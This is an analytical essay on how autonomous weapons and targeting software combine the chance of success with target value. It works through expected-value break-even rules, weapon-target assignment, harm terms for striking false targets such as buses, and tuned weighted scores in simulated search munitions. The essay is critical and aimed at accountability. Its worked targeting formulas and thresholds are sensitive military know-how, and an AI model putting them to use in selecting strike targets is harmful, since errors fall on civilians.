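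The other CARVER factors include how easily the attacker can reach, recognize and damage the target. These affect the chance of success, so multiplying a combined CARVER score by that chance would count it twice. The manual's list of high-payoff targets also combines importance with the chance of success, because staffs consider whether they can detect and engage a target when they rank it.

Questions about trade-offs can produce importance scores that make sense to multiply by the chance of success. An analyst could ask the commander what chance of destroying the radar would be as good as certainly destroying the truck. If the answer is one in ten, the radar is worth ten trucks to that commander. People find such questions difficult and may answer differently the next day, but their answers do measure importance on the scale the formula requires.

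### An estimate or a choice

A target's importance could be a fact that experts estimate or something that a commander decides. The methods based on comparisons suggest that it is a fact to be estimated. Ünver and Gürbüz acknowledge that their model relies heavily on experts' judgement, and they want experts who can weigh military, technical and political information. The US Army manual defines a target's importance by its potential contribution to the commander's objectives, which is consistent with both views.

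Once the objectives are fixed, a target's importance is largely a factual question. An attacker may destroy a bridge to delay the enemy by a week and then find that the enemy had a ford nearby. A better-informed expert might have pointed out the mistake beforehand. But no expert can discover how much a week's delay is worth compared with saving a depot. Someone has to choose, and calling the result an expert estimate makes that choice easy to overlook.

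I think importance is partly an empirical estimate and partly a value judgment, and a designer could usefully keep the two separate. Evidence can correct the estimate of how long the delay will last, while whoever is responsible for the operation decides what a day's delay is worth.

The importance of a target also changes during a battle. According to the manual, railway bridges may be less critical as targets when there are few locomotives. Staffs draw up a separate list of high-payoff targets for each phase of an operation. A target's worth can also depend on what else the attacker has destroyed. According to the manual, a network can survive the loss of one or even several members, and the aim is to remove enough critical ones at nearly the same time. The first removal may therefore achieve almost nothing by itself, which a fixed value for each target cannot reflect.

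An autonomous weapon carries the importance ratings of its targets with it. Suppose the designers rate a radar at 100 because friendly aircraft have to fly past it at dawn, and the commander cancels the flight after the weapon has launched. Without a radio link, the weapon will keep using the rating of 100, though its estimate of the chance of success might still be accurate.

### Who may change the number

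Under the US Army's procedure, a working group recommends the order of the targets and the commander approves the list. The staff must note any conflict between the proposed list and the commander's guidance. Commanders can delegate authority over targeting or keep it.

In the air-defence system that Roux and van Vuuren propose, the operator can also ignore a threat ranking, choose which models to use and switch off the probability model if the data are poor. They argue that developers should not try to replace the operator. Starý and colleagues let commanders change the weights to suit their tactics. The "aggressive" setting gives 0.6 to the chance of interception and 0.1 to cost, and the "sustainable" setting gives 0.4 to each.

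Someone still has to turn the approved list into numbers before a weapon can multiply a target's importance by the chance of success. In the example with targets A and B, the programmer who replaced 3 and 2 with 9 and 3 changed which target the weapon would attack without changing the order that the commander had approved. Because this looks like a technical detail, it could easily escape the approval that a change to the list would need. If the commander is to answer for the choice of targets, he or she has to approve the numbers too, or at least the trade-offs they imply. RUSI's *Modern Targeting in European Militaries* (2026), a paper from a British defence think tank, calls for clear frameworks for human control and accountability in automated targeting. Such a framework could usefully settle who has authority over these numbers.

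### Why write the number down at all

Officers who rank targets by judgement alone also weigh importance against the chance of success, but they don't state how much weight each gets. Those weights may change when an officer is tired, and they may differ between two officers on the same day. Software with a fixed table of values treats the same inputs the same way every time. It is also fast. Ünver and Gürbüz report that their calculation takes less than a second once the experts have made their comparisons.

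Explicit numbers are easier to criticize than an officer's intuition. Anyone who reads the equations of Starý and colleagues can see that a higher threat coefficient makes a shot less attractive. The same tendency would be much harder to notice in an experienced officer, who might sincerely deny it.

The usual objection is that numbers look more exact than they are. Ünver and Gürbüz give two fighters threat values of 0.1168 and 0.1138, a difference of under 3%. Those values depend on expert comparisons and on a scenario for which the researchers generated several inputs at random. An operator who saw only the ranking would see one fighter in fifth place and the other in sixth, with no reason to suspect that a slightly different answer from one expert might have swapped them.

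I think this is a good objection to treating the numbers as precise, but not to using them. A designer can check how far a value would have to move before the decision changed. The drone in the opening example had a 0.2 chance of destroying the radar and a 0.9 chance of destroying the truck, so it attacks the radar as long as the radar is worth more than 4.5 trucks. The designers valued the radar at ten trucks. Even if that was twice its true value, correcting it wouldn't change the target. If the experts' answers had ranged from three trucks to six, the formula would still have selected a target, but the choice would have depended on which expert the designers asked.

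## Multiplying probability by value

The simplest way to combine the two estimates is to multiply them and compare the product with the cost of the attack. Call the probability of success p, the target value V and the cost of the weapon c. A successful attack gains V and uses up the weapon, so it is worth V − c. A failed attack is worth −c. The expected value of attacking is therefore

p(V − c) + (1 − p)(−c) = pV − c

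Holding fire gains nothing and costs nothing. A rule that maximises expected value therefore attacks whenever pV is greater than c, which is the same as

p > c/V

The fraction c/V is the break-even probability, the lowest chance of success at which a weapon following the rule still attacks. If the weapon costs 1 and the target is worth 100, the break-even probability is 1%. The weapon will therefore attack when its chance of success is 2%, and on average 49 out of 50 such attacks will fail. The one that succeeds gains 100, twice the cost of all 50 weapons.

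Cheap weapons and valuable targets both lower the break-even probability:

| Weapon cost | Target worth 10 | Target worth 100 | Target worth 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| 1 | 10% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 5 | 50% | 5% | 0.5% |

The minimum probability of success at which a drone will attack depends only on the ratio of the drone's price to the target's value. If the price falls to a tenth and someone updates it in the software, the drone will attack at a tenth of the probability it needed before, without anyone having to decide that worse odds are acceptable.

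### When the cost is a missed opportunity

A munition already in the air won't come back, so its purchase price no longer affects whether it should attack now. Attacking now gives up the chance of finding a better target.

*Task Allocation for Wide Area Search Munitions* (Schumacher, Chandler and Rasmussen, 2002) simulates eight small munitions with up to 30 minutes of fuel. The score for attacking a target is the chance that the software has identified its type correctly, times the chance of destroying it, times its value. Two further factors favour munitions that can arrive sooner or are already assigned to the task. The score for continuing to search starts at the value of the most valuable target type and falls steadily to zero as the fuel runs out.

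The best targets in the simulation are worth 10 and the next best 7. Suppose a munition finds one worth 7, with a 0.9 chance of correct identification and a 0.9 chance of destroying it. Without the two further factors, the attack scores 5.67. With 20 minutes of fuel left, searching scores 6.67, so the munition keeps searching. With 15 minutes left, searching scores 5, so it attacks. With one minute left, searching scores only 0.33, so the munition would attack the same target even if its overall chance of success were 5%.

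Schumacher and colleagues fixed their simulated munitions' chance of destroying a target at 0.9 and allowed no attack below a 90% chance of correct identification. Without those two settings, the formula would make a munition less and less selective towards the end of its flight. The researchers call choosing these values one of the critical questions, and they used a simplified scheme instead of calculating the full probabilities.

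### Allotting many weapons

With several weapons and several targets, the same multiplication leads to the weapon-target assignment problem, which is to allot weapons to targets so as to maximise expected damage or minimise expected loss. If the weapons are identical, the quantity to minimise is

V₁(1 − p₁)^x₁ + V₂(1 − p₂)^x₂ + …

Here x₁ is the number of weapons sent at target 1, and (1 − p₁)^x₁ is the chance that the target survives all of them. Each term is therefore the expected surviving value of one target. The air-defence software Truter describes is designed to minimise the sum of these terms.

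Bellman's *On the Optimal Use of Guided Missiles — I* (1956) studied how to allocate missiles among targets. Merrill Flood suggested the target-assignment model at a Princeton conference in March 1957, according to a letter titled *Flood's Assignment Model for Small Kill Levels*. The economist Alan Manne then simplified the model so that linear programming, a standard method for large allocation problems, could solve it approximately. His paper, *A Target-Assignment Problem*, appeared in 1958 in the journal that also published the letter. Later work usually credits the problem to Manne, including Mobility Engineering Tech's *Real-Time Heuristics and Metaheuristics for Static and Dynamic Weapon Target Assignments*, a summary of a US Air Force dissertation.

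This version of the problem assigns no cost to weapons. Every extra weapon with any chance of success lowers the total a little, so the best solution uses all of them. If each weapon has a cost, the best solution may hold some back.

Two papers include that cost. *Probabilistic Weapon-Target Allocation Models for the Critical Infrastructure Protection* (Norkin, 2026) sets out a version that maximises expected damage minus the cost of the weapons fired. *Distributed Marginal Return* (Mammadov, Pearce and colleagues, 2026) adds the cost of the weapons to the target value expected to survive and minimises the sum. In this method, vehicles without a central commander bid for targets by radio, and each applies the break-even rule to one weapon at a time, offering it only if firing it would reduce the sum.

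Mammadov and colleagues tested the method on random problems with up to 30 targets, 15 vehicles and 10 weapons per vehicle. It reached a lower total score than two rival methods, in fewer rounds of messages. Because the target values and kill probabilities were random, the tests show that the method minimises the score well but not whether the score is a good guide to whom to attack. They also write that advanced assignment methods minimise collateral damage, but their own formula has no term for it.

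### What another shot is worth

A second weapon sent at the same target helps only if the first one fails. If the shots are independent, the nth shot is worth

V × p × (1 − p)^(n−1)

With p = 0.1 and V = 100, the first shot is worth 10, the second 9 and the third 8.1. The 22nd is worth 1.09 and the 23rd 0.98. If each weapon costs 1, the rule justifies up to 22 shots at one target. Together they have a 90% chance of destroying it, although each weapon has only a 10% chance on its own.

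These diminishing returns are also a reason to spread weapons over several targets. Suppose a second target is worth 20, and each shot at it has a 0.4 chance of destroying it. The first shot at it is worth 8 and the second 4.8. An attacker with six weapons could assign them one by one, each time choosing the shot that adds the most value. The first three go to the big target, the fourth to the small one, and the last two to the big one. *On Optimum Target Assignments* gave an algorithm for problems of this kind in 1959. Hosein and Athans (1990), in *Preferential Defense Strategies. Part I*, prove that choosing step by step gives the best overall result as long as the returns on each target keep diminishing and the weapons are identical. With different kinds of weapon, the problem is much harder, and engineers mostly use approximate solutions for large cases.

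The 22 shots make sense only if the target is certainly real. If the 10% is instead the chance that the target is real, and any shot would certainly destroy it, every shot after the first is worth nothing. Software that stores only p = 0.1 can't distinguish the two cases, so it would fire all 22 shots in both.

The value of the next shot also depends on whether the attacker sees the result of each shot before firing again. If it sees that the target has survived, and the chance is still known to be 10%, the next shot is worth 10 again, not 9. The attacker can then stop as soon as the target is destroyed, which takes ten shots on average. But under this rule, the attacker never gives up on a surviving target, because each new shot is worth as much as the first.

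### The harm of a mistake

So far, a failed attack has cost only the weapon. Suppose instead that there is a chance m of striking a false target, and that the designers give this outcome a harm of H. The expected value becomes

pV − c − mH

Suppose p = 0.05, V = 100, c = 1 and m = 0.3. In the remaining 65% of cases, the weapon neither destroys the target nor causes the harm. Without the harm term, the attack is worth 5 − 1 = +4. With a harm of 10, it is worth 5 − 1 − 3 = +1 and the weapon attacks, but with a harm of 20, it is worth 5 − 1 − 6 = −2 and the weapon holds fire.

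The sensor data are the same in both cases, but the decision changes when the harm assigned to striking a false target reaches about 13. Nobody can determine by measurement whether the right figure is 10 or 20, so somebody has to choose it. Even at 20, striking a false target counts as only a fifth as bad as destroying the real one is good, which may be reasonable if the false target is an abandoned truck but not if it is a bus full of passengers.

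A single figure for harm also has to cover every kind of false target. If nine out of ten false targets are abandoned vehicles with a harm of zero and the tenth is a bus with a harm of 200, the average is 20, which is high enough that the weapon should hold fire, but a designer who considers only the typical false target will enter zero.

Holding fire can do harm too, particularly in air defence. Signal detection theory, which studies decisions based on uncertain signals, accounts for this by giving separate values to four outcomes. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) applies it to an operator and an automated system that both classify objects as targets or noise. Suppose engaging a real target is worth +10, missing one −10, engaging a false target −40 and leaving a false target alone 0. If q is the chance that the object is real,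 engaging is worth 10q − 40(1 − q) and holding fire is worth −10q, so engaging is better when q is above two-thirds. If engaging a false target is worth −20 instead, engaging is better when q is above one-half.

An operator and the software may assign different values to these outcomes. If the operator assigns −40 to a mistaken engagement and the software uses −20, their decisions will differ for every object with a chance between a half and two-thirds of being real, even if their estimates of that chance are the same. In a decision-support system, the operator can reject the software's recommendation, but an autonomous weapon acts on the software's value of −20.

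*Information-Theoretic Aggregation of Ethical Attributes in Simulated-Command* (2025) proposes an autonomous weapon that derives even the weights itself. The weapon would run through simulated scenarios with different levels of force protection and proportionality, derive weights for these two attributes, and then decide whether to fire. People would still have chosen the attributes and the method for deriving the weights, but it would be harder to find anyone who had decided how much a mistake should count.

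### Learning from misses

A known 10% chance of hitting can justify firing indefinitely, but an attacker who has only estimated that chance should start to doubt it after repeated misses. *Naval Gunfire Support Under Uncertainty* (Keevers, 2017), an analysis from Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group, models this doubt. A ship fires at a target on land. Each shot costs 1, one hit destroys the target, and the ship sees at once whether it has hit. If the target survives, the attacker loses r.

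If the ship knows its chance of a hit, θ, the marginal value of a shot is rθ − 1. The ship should fire if θ is above 1/r and withdraw if it is below. This threshold is the break-even probability c/V, with the cost c equal to 1 and the value V equal to r.

In Keevers's main case, the ship doesn't know θ. It starts with a belief that works roughly like a record of α earlier hits and β earlier misses, so its first estimate is α/(α + β). After n misses in a row, the marginal value of another shot is

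r × α/(α + β + n) − 1

Suppose the target is worth 20 shots. A ship whose record is 1 hit and 9 misses would report a 10% chance of success before the battle, and another shot stops being worthwhile after ten more misses. A ship whose record is 10 hits and 90 misses would also report 10%, but it should keep firing for up to a hundred more misses, because ten more misses barely change an estimate based on such a long record.

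Keevers compares five strategies. The best one updates the estimate after every shot and withdraws when the marginal value reaches zero. A strategy that also updates, but uses the most likely value of θ instead of the average, does almost as well. The other three are to withdraw at once, to fire until the target is destroyed, and to decide once from the first estimate.

Never updating the estimate can be worse than not fighting. Suppose a target is worth 5 shots and the ship's record is 2 hits and 6 misses. The ship first estimates a 25% chance of a hit, so it expects to gain 1.25 shots' worth of value from a shot that uses 1, and it opens fire. If it never updates, it fires until it hits, which takes seven shots on average, while withdrawing at once would lose only 5. A ship that updates fires at most twice before the marginal value of another shot reaches zero, and it loses 4.67 on average.

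Firing until the target is destroyed can take far more shots. If the starting record contains only one hit, the expected number of shots is infinite, because the true chance of a hit may be so close to zero that the ship would fire almost forever. Keevers finds that the simple strategies do well when the ship already has a firm estimate, but badly when the estimate is vague or close to the break-even point, as it is likely to be for a low-odds attack.

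When there are several identical targets, a shot at one also helps the ship estimate its chance of hitting the others. Suppose each target is worth 10 shots and the record is 1 hit and 10 misses. With a single target, the first shot has an expected gain of 0.91 shots, less than the one shot it uses, so the ship should withdraw. With two targets, a hit on the first would raise the estimated chance of a hit from 9% to 17% and make the second worth attacking. That possibility adds 0.17 to the expected gain, bringing it to 1.08, so the ship should fire.

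Keevers calls this a toy problem, and it includes no false targets and no harm to anyone else. Treating a shot as an experiment looks less attractive when people may be living where it lands. The method also requires someone to see the result. A drone that explodes on impact can't use the result of a miss to adjust its aim, and the next drone benefits only if somebody has watched and changed its settings. Keevers mentions work on cases in which the ship only sometimes receives information about the outcome. In those cases, a miss can even raise the value of the next shot.

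### Does it make sense to maximise expected value?

The main argument for multiplying probability by value concerns long runs of attacks. Suppose a force has 1,000 weapons, and each can attack either a target worth 10 with a 0.6 chance of success or a target worth 100 with a 0.1 chance. If the force attacks only at even odds or better, it destroys about 600 small targets, worth 6,000. If it follows expected value, it destroys about 100 large ones, worth 10,000, even though nine in ten attacks fail. The argument assumes that the values are comparable, the probabilities are reliable, attacks repeat often enough for the results to average out, and the calculation includes every expense and harm.

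To subtract c from pV, the attacker has to value weapons and targets in the same unit. It can postpone this by treating the survival of targets and the use of weapons as two separate objectives, as *Fully Tensorized GPU-accelerated Multi-population Evolutionary Algorithm for Constrained Multiobjective Optimization Problems* (2025) does when it uses weapon-target assignment to test a general optimisation method. Such methods produce a range of plans, from those that use few weapons and achieve little to those that use many and achieve more. But someone still has to select a plan, and an officer who uses five more missiles to remove three more points of target value has judged that those points are worth the missiles. Norkin suggests that a defender who finds it hard to compare the sites under attack can maximise the chance of stopping every attacker. This needs no values, but it treats losing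 a warehouse as just as bad as losing a power station. So attackers and defenders can hardly avoid comparing values. Using a single unit is quite reasonable for missiles and radars, but much less so once the false targets include people.

The second premise, that the probabilities are reliable, is weakest for high-value targets, where the rule permits attacks that are unlikely to succeed. With V = 100 and c = 1, an attack with a 2% chance of success gains 1 on average, and an attack with a 0.5% chance loses 0.5. Telling these apart takes a lot of testing, because a weapon with a 2% chance would have no successes in 100 realistic trials 13% of the time. *A Decision-driven Methodology for Designing Uncertainty-aware AI Self-Assessment* (2024) gives a milder example, an uncrewed aircraft that minimises expected cost when it decides whether to follow a vehicle or keep scanning. Even there, the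 recognition software's probabilities have what the paper calls a "tremendous effect" on the action.

Errors in the estimates don't cancel out, because the rule acts on high estimates and ignores low ones. Suppose an attack on any of a hundred objects has a 0.5% chance of success, but the software estimates 2% for 25 of them and zero for the other 75. The estimates are right on average, but the weapons attack only the 25 overrated objects. The predicted gain is 1 per attack, while the actual result is an average loss of 0.5.

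Repetition is also less common than the argument implies. A force with five weapons that follows expected value in the earlier example has a 59% chance of destroying nothing, compared with 1% if it attacks the small targets. Norkin notes that the average value of the targets hit may not be enough to judge a plan, since "some targets must be hit with almost certainty", so he sets a minimum chance of success for those targets. Volle's *Cooperative control methods for the weapon target assignment problem* likewise has weapons aim for a specified probability of kill on each target. It also proposes scores that may behave better than the classical ones when there are few weapons per target. Even a large force may not achieve the average result if all its weapons share the same mistake.

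John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that anyone whose choices between gambles meet a few consistency conditions acts as if maximising an expected value, even in a gamble taken only once. But the values in their theorem are derived from those choices and already include the person's attitude to risk. A commander provides such a value by accepting a one-in-ten chance of hitting the radar in place of a certain hit on a truck. If a panel instead rates the radar 100 because it seems about ten times as important as the truck, the rating doesn't come from choices between gambles, so the worry about one-off attacks remains.

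The calculation rarely includes everything lost by firing. The simple rule counts only an interceptor's price, but a fired interceptor can't be used against a later target. Mobility Engineering Tech describes one version of the assignment problem in which the defender keeps some interceptors for a second wave, and another in which it checks the result of the first shots before firing more. Suppose there is an even chance that a second aircraft worth 60 will arrive, and the last interceptor would have a 0.7 chance of stopping it. Keeping the interceptor is then worth 0.5 × 0.7 × 60 = 21. If we ignore its price, firing it at a first aircraft worth 100 breaks even at a 21% chance of success, compared with 1% under the simple rule.

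### The military case for attacks that will probably fail

Some low-odds attacks make military sense. One reason is saturation, in which an attacker sends more weapons than the defence can stop. Hosein and Athans give an example with ten missiles aimed at one site. Each interceptor has an 80% chance of stopping a missile, and a missile that gets through has a 90% chance of destroying the site. If the defender fires one interceptor at each missile, each missile has only an 18% chance of destroying the site, but together the ten have an 86% chance. If the defender fires two at each missile, using twenty interceptors in all, the chance for each missile drops to under 4%, but the site still has about a 31% chance of being destroyed.

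The example also shows a flaw in testing one shot at a time. If the defender fires only one interceptor, at least nine missiles still get through and the site is almost certainly lost, so the first interceptor adds almost nothing. Software that weighs each shot's benefit against the interceptor's value would never fire it. Thirty interceptors, three for each missile, would save the site 93% of the time. If the site is valued at 100 and each interceptor at 1, this plan gains an average of 93 and uses up 30. Returns increase before they diminish, so the software has to compare whole plans. Hosein and Athans find that the best plan often defends some sites heavily and leaves others with nothing.

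Another reason is suppression. A radar crew that sees a missile coming may switch the radar off, which helps the attacker's aircraft even if the missile misses. If the attack gains S whether or not it destroys anything, the rule becomes pV + S > c, and a large enough S justifies an attack with no chance of destroying the target. It might be clearer to count such an attack as a likely success, since its intended effect is to silence the radar. Either way, designers need evidence for S, because without it they could easily justify almost any shot.

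The case is most convincing when a defender is protecting something irreplaceable. If a missile is about to hit a crowded ship and the last interceptor has a 5% chance of stopping it, holding fire gains almost nothing and gives up the only chance of stopping it. This argument depends on the object being a missile, and Patriot crews in Iraq twice had reason to believe that friendly aircraft were missiles. The same argument is much harder to make for a drone searching for a valuable radar, because the drone can usually fly on and the radar may not be threatening anyone at that moment.

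One objection is that an attack can have serious consequences even if it fails. Suppose any attempt on a radar across a border has a 2% chance of provoking a retaliation that does 1,000 units of damage. This adds an expected loss of 20 to each attempt. For a target worth 100 and a weapon worth 1, the break-even probability rises from 1% to 21%. Firing can also reveal where the attacker is. Mammadov and colleagues keep radio messages to a minimum because transmissions can give away a vehicle's position, but their formula leaves out that danger. These risks matter most for attacks that are unlikely to succeed. At a 5% chance of success, an attacker needs twenty attempts on average to destroy one target, and each attempt carries the same risk of retaliation or discovery.

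The other objection is that a huge target value magnifies small errors in the probability. Suppose the designers give a missile launcher a value of 10,000 and the weapon itself a value of 1. An attack is then worthwhile if its chance of success is above 0.01%. Recognition software seldom rules anything out, and it might give a passing bus a 0.1% chance of being the launcher. If the weapon has an even chance of destroying whatever it attacks, its estimated chance of success is 0.05%. Multiplied by 10,000, this gives 5, which is more than the weapon's value of 1, so the weapon attacks the bus, even though the 0.1% may have been only noise in the software and the true chance zero.

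A harm term can prevent this attack if the designers set H above about 8. But if a commander later raises the launcher's value to 100,000, the weapon will attack the bus unless someone also raises H to about 98. Raising V without raising H lowers the relative weight of the people on the bus. A cap on V or a minimum for p would also prevent the attack.

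## Adding weighted factors into a score

A weighted sum is a score made by multiplying each factor by a weight and adding the results. Each factor needs only a scale, so a designer can combine importance, time, distance and price even though they have no common unit.

With two factors, the score is

S = w₁p + w₂I

Here p is the chance of success, I is the target's importance on a scale from 0 to 1, and w₁ and w₂ are the weights. Suppose a designer gives the chance of success a weight of 0.3 and importance a weight of 0.7, and the weapon attacks anything that scores at least 0.6. It detects a missile launcher with an importance of 0.95, which it has a 5% chance of destroying, and a truck with an importance of 0.4, which it has a 90% chance of destroying:

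Launcher: 0.3 × 0.05 + 0.7 × 0.95 = 0.68
Truck: 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.55

The weapon attacks the launcher rather than the truck. Multiplying the same estimates gives 0.0475 for the launcher and 0.36 for the truck, so the truck scores more than seven times as high.

If the chance of destroying the launcher fell to zero, the launcher would still score 0.665 and the weapon would still attack it. The chance might be zero because the target is out of reach or is not a launcher.

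### How one factor makes up for another

A score allows compensation when a high value on one factor can make up for a low value on another. In this example, an extra 0.1 of importance makes up for a chance of success 23 percentage points lower. A target with an importance above about 0.86 passes the threshold whatever its chance of success. The chance of success can add at most 0.3 to the score, so the truck can't pass. Even if the attack were certain to succeed, the truck's score would be only 0.58.

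A designer can check for this before running any simulation by comparing each factor's weight with the threshold. If the weight is larger, that factor can trigger an attack by itself. Raising the threshold to 0.75 would fix the problem here, since importance contributes at most 0.7. The weapon would then need at least a 28% chance of success to attack the launcher.

Multiplying the factors also lets high importance make up for a low chance of success, so an expected-value rule can favour attacks that will probably fail. But if the chance of success halves, the importance must double to keep the score the same, and if the chance is zero, the score is zero however important the target is.

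Adding makes sense when an improvement in one factor is worth the same whatever the other factors are. Someone choosing a flat, for example, might value an extra room about equally whether the flat is near the station or far from it. The chance of success and the importance of a target don't work like this, because a more important target is worth nothing extra to an attacker who is certain to miss it. With adding, raising the importance from 0.4 to 0.95 still adds 0.385 to the score, whatever the chance of success.

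Adding works better for calculating a target's importance than for combining importance with the chance of success. If destroying a radar would open a route for aircraft and also cut a data link, a designer can reasonably add the values of the two effects, as long as neither depends on the other, and then multiply the total by the chance of success.

### Gillen's rule for joining an attack

Gillen used a weighted sum in the simulated search munitions of his 2001 thesis. Lockheed Martin had written the original simulation for an experimental US Air Force munition, and Gillen modified it to study cooperation between generic ones. When a munition identified a target, it attacked and sent the target's position and type to the others within radio range. Each of the others then had to decide, over and over, whether to leave its search pattern and join the attack. It calculated

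a₁ × elapsed time + a₂ × priority + a₃ × range rate − a₄ × munitions already engaged

and joined if the total exceeded 1. The four letters a₁ to a₄ are the weights.

Elapsed time is the share of the 20-minute search that the munition has used. The thesis calls this factor "fuel remaining", although it rises as the fuel runs down. Priority is 1 for a high-priority target and 0.5 for a low-priority one.

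Range rate describes how fast the distance to the target is changing. It is 0 if the munition is flying straight towards the target and 1 if it is flying straight away. A munition flying away scores higher because one already heading for the target may pass over it anyway without leaving its search pattern.

The last factor counts the munitions engaged on the target beyond the first. It lowers the score to keep the munitions from all attacking the same target.

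Suppose all four weights are 0.6, the range rate is 0.5 and one munition has engaged a low-priority target. After 5 minutes, another munition's score is 0.15 + 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.75, so it keeps searching. After 13.3 minutes, the score passes 1 and the munition joins the attack, although nothing about the target has changed. For a high-priority target, the munition would have joined after 3.3 minutes.

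None of the four factors measures the chance of success, so the score is no lower when a target report is probably wrong or when the warhead can barely damage the target. The simulation did include two safeguards. A munition could not join if it lacked the fuel to reach the target. The score determined where a munition went, but on arrival its own software had to recognise the target, in a second classification, before it attacked.

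### Four battlefields, four sets of weights

Gillen tuned the weights by running the simulation 200 times for each of many combinations and fitting curved surfaces to the results to estimate where performance peaked. He kept the threshold at 1 throughout. This did not limit the search, because doubling the threshold and all the weights would leave every decision the same.

His battlefield covered about 300 square kilometres and held three high-priority targets, five low-priority targets, two non-targets and scattered clutter that the software could mistake for a target. Eight munitions searched it in two groups of four. The four scenarios differed in the chance that a hit destroyed the target and in whether the targets were spread out or clustered within four square kilometres. The last column shows how much better the munitions did with the tuned rule than without cooperation, averaged over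 four measures of performance.

| Chance that a hit kills | Targets | Weight on priority | Weight on range rate | Weight on munitions engaged | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Clustered | 0.14 | 0.35 | 0 | 7.5% |
| 0.8 | Clustered | 0.36 | 0.42 | 0 | 5.4% |
| 0.5 | Spread out | 0.48 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 5.0% |
| 0.8 | Spread out | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.15 | 5.3% |

With the weaker warhead, elapsed time had the largest weight, at 0.77 when the targets were clustered and 0.71 when they were spread out. With the stronger warhead, the weights on time, priority and range rate were more even.

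The first row shows that a factor can be in the formula and still have little effect on the score. Priority has a weight of 0.14, so a high-priority target scores only 0.07 more than a low-priority one. Elapsed time makes up that difference in less than two minutes. A commander who knew only that the rule "takes priority into account" might expect priority to matter much more.

The averaged improvement also hides the fact that not every measure improved. In the third scenario, the number of different targets destroyed fell slightly, from 2.72 to 2.70, while the number of lethal hits, which includes hits on targets already destroyed, rose by 9%. The average is a weighted sum of the four measures with equal weights, so the extra hits on destroyed targets made up for the targets that the munitions no longer found.

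### Why the weights did not transfer

Gillen then ran each scenario with the weights tuned for the others. In most cases the rule did between 0% and 2% better than no cooperation, and sometimes it did worse. He found only a loose connection between the weights and the battlefields, apart from a general advantage in waiting until late in the search before joining an attack. Most of the gain came from tuning the weights to facts that the munitions would have to discover. This is a serious weakness, because someone launching them would not know how the targets were spread out.

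Cooperation could also spread mistakes. If one munition mistook a harmless object for a launcher and reported it, the others might abandon their search to join the attack. With the weights from the first scenario, this rarely made the munitions perform worse than they would have alone, because the high weight on elapsed time made them join late. When false targets were common, most munitions had already attacked one by then. When Gillen lowered that weight and raised any of the others, more munitions joined early and performance fell.

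Failing to recognise real targets mattered less, as long as attacks on false ones stayed rare. A munition that had flown past a launcher without recognising it could return for a second look when another munition reported the launcher.

In a final test, Gillen varied the number of real targets from 2 to 26, keeping them spread out. At every density, the cooperating munitions destroyed slightly fewer distinct targets but scored higher on a formula that gave extra credit for hitting high-priority targets.

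### What the performance formula rewarded

That formula was also one of the four measures that Gillen used to tune the weights, and he gave it the most importance:

2 × hits on high-priority targets + hits on low-priority targets − hits on non-targets

A hit on a low-priority target cancels out one hit on a non-target, and a hit on a high-priority target cancels out two. The non-targets in the simulation could be military or civilian. If the eight munitions hit four trucks and four civilian vehicles, they would score zero, the same as if they had not attacked. A change in the weights that led to three more hits on trucks and two more on civilian vehicles would count as an improvement.

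The formula includes the penalty for mistakes that Gillen wanted, but the penalty is small. It is also easy to miss because it doesn't appear in the rule that the munitions follow. An engineer could inspect all four weights on board without finding the judgement that a civilian vehicle is worth one truck.

The formula also counts every hit, even one that destroys nothing or strikes a target that is already wrecked. This caused problems a year later, when another Air Force student reused the formula.

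Dunkel (2002), in *Investigation of Cooperative Behavior in Autonomous Wide Area Search Munitions*, tried to improve on Gillen's rule, which he thought had too little theory behind it. He pointed out that elapsed time might have dominated either because it was the most important factor or because the other factors were poor choices.

Dunkel replaced the sum with a product. The benefit of an attack was the chance that it would succeed, times the chance that the target had survived any earlier attacks, times a factor for the time left after reaching it. For low-priority targets, he multiplied the result by a weight. A second weight balanced attacking a known target against searching for another. The munitions then divided the tasks among themselves to maximise the total benefit. Dunkel tuned the two weights to increase the number of targets destroyed and the score on Gillen's formula, giving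 each measure equal importance.

The first results disappointed him. With the stronger warhead and no false targets, cooperative attacks nearly doubled the formula's score, from 6.13 to 11.99, but the number of targets destroyed fell from 1.63 to 1.34 as the munitions kept attacking the same few targets. The tuning had given no weight to further searching in any scenario, because repeated hits on a known high-priority target raised the score more easily.

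Dunkel concluded that he had optimised the wrong measures. He replaced Gillen's formula with the number of attacks on false targets, which he tried to minimise, and ran a smaller set of scenarios again with the weaker warhead. At the highest rate of false attacks that he tested, the results were:

| Form of cooperation | Targets destroyed | Attacks on false targets |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.39 | 3.72 |
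| Joining attacks | 0 | 0 |
| Joining attacks and checking each other's classifications | 1.78 | 0.41 |

For munitions that joined attacks without checking, tuning had produced weights that prevented every attack, which was the best result they could achieve by the revised measures. Munitions that looked at an object several times before attacking did much better, though when there were no false targets, they destroyed slightly fewer real targets than munitions working alone.

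Dunkel had also corrected several mistakes in his benefit calculations before the second round, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the change came from the new measures. One mistake, which multiplying probabilities did not prevent, had made the estimated benefit of searching fall too quickly, so munitions attacked too early. Still, the score doubled while fewer targets were destroyed, which is good evidence against the old formula because both figures come from the same simulated battles.

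### A target that changes the choice between two others

To add factors measured in different units, the software first has to put them on a common scale. It often does this by dividing each number by the highest one among the targets in view, so the score of one target depends on which others are present.

Suppose a weapon scores targets on value and urgency, with equal weights. Target A has a value of 6 and an urgency of 9, and target B has a value of 9 and an urgency of 5. Then target C appears, with a value of 1 and an urgency of 18:

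| | Value | Urgency | Score before C appears | Score after C appears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 9 | 0.83 | 0.58 |
| B | 9 | 5 | 0.78 | 0.64 |
| C | 1 | 18 | – | 0.56 |

The weapon ranks A above B until C appears, then ranks B above A, even though A and B have not changed and C itself ranks last. C's urgency is twice the previous highest, which halves the urgency scores of A and B. A loses more points because urgency contributed more to its total.

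C could be a decoy, or a bus that the software has misclassified. The weapon would never attack C, but C's presence would determine which of the other two the weapon attacked.

Decision theorists call this rank reversal. *On Intensity of Preference Rank Reversal in the AHP* (2025) traces its study to Belton and Gear, who found it in the analytic hierarchy process, the method of paired comparisons. Saaty, who invented the method, and Luis Vargas replied that a reversal can be legitimate, because a new option may change the context of the decision. This can be true of targets. If C is a second launcher heading for the same place as A, it may show what the enemy is planning. But in the example, C adds no information about A or B, and the ranking changes only because the software divides by a different number.

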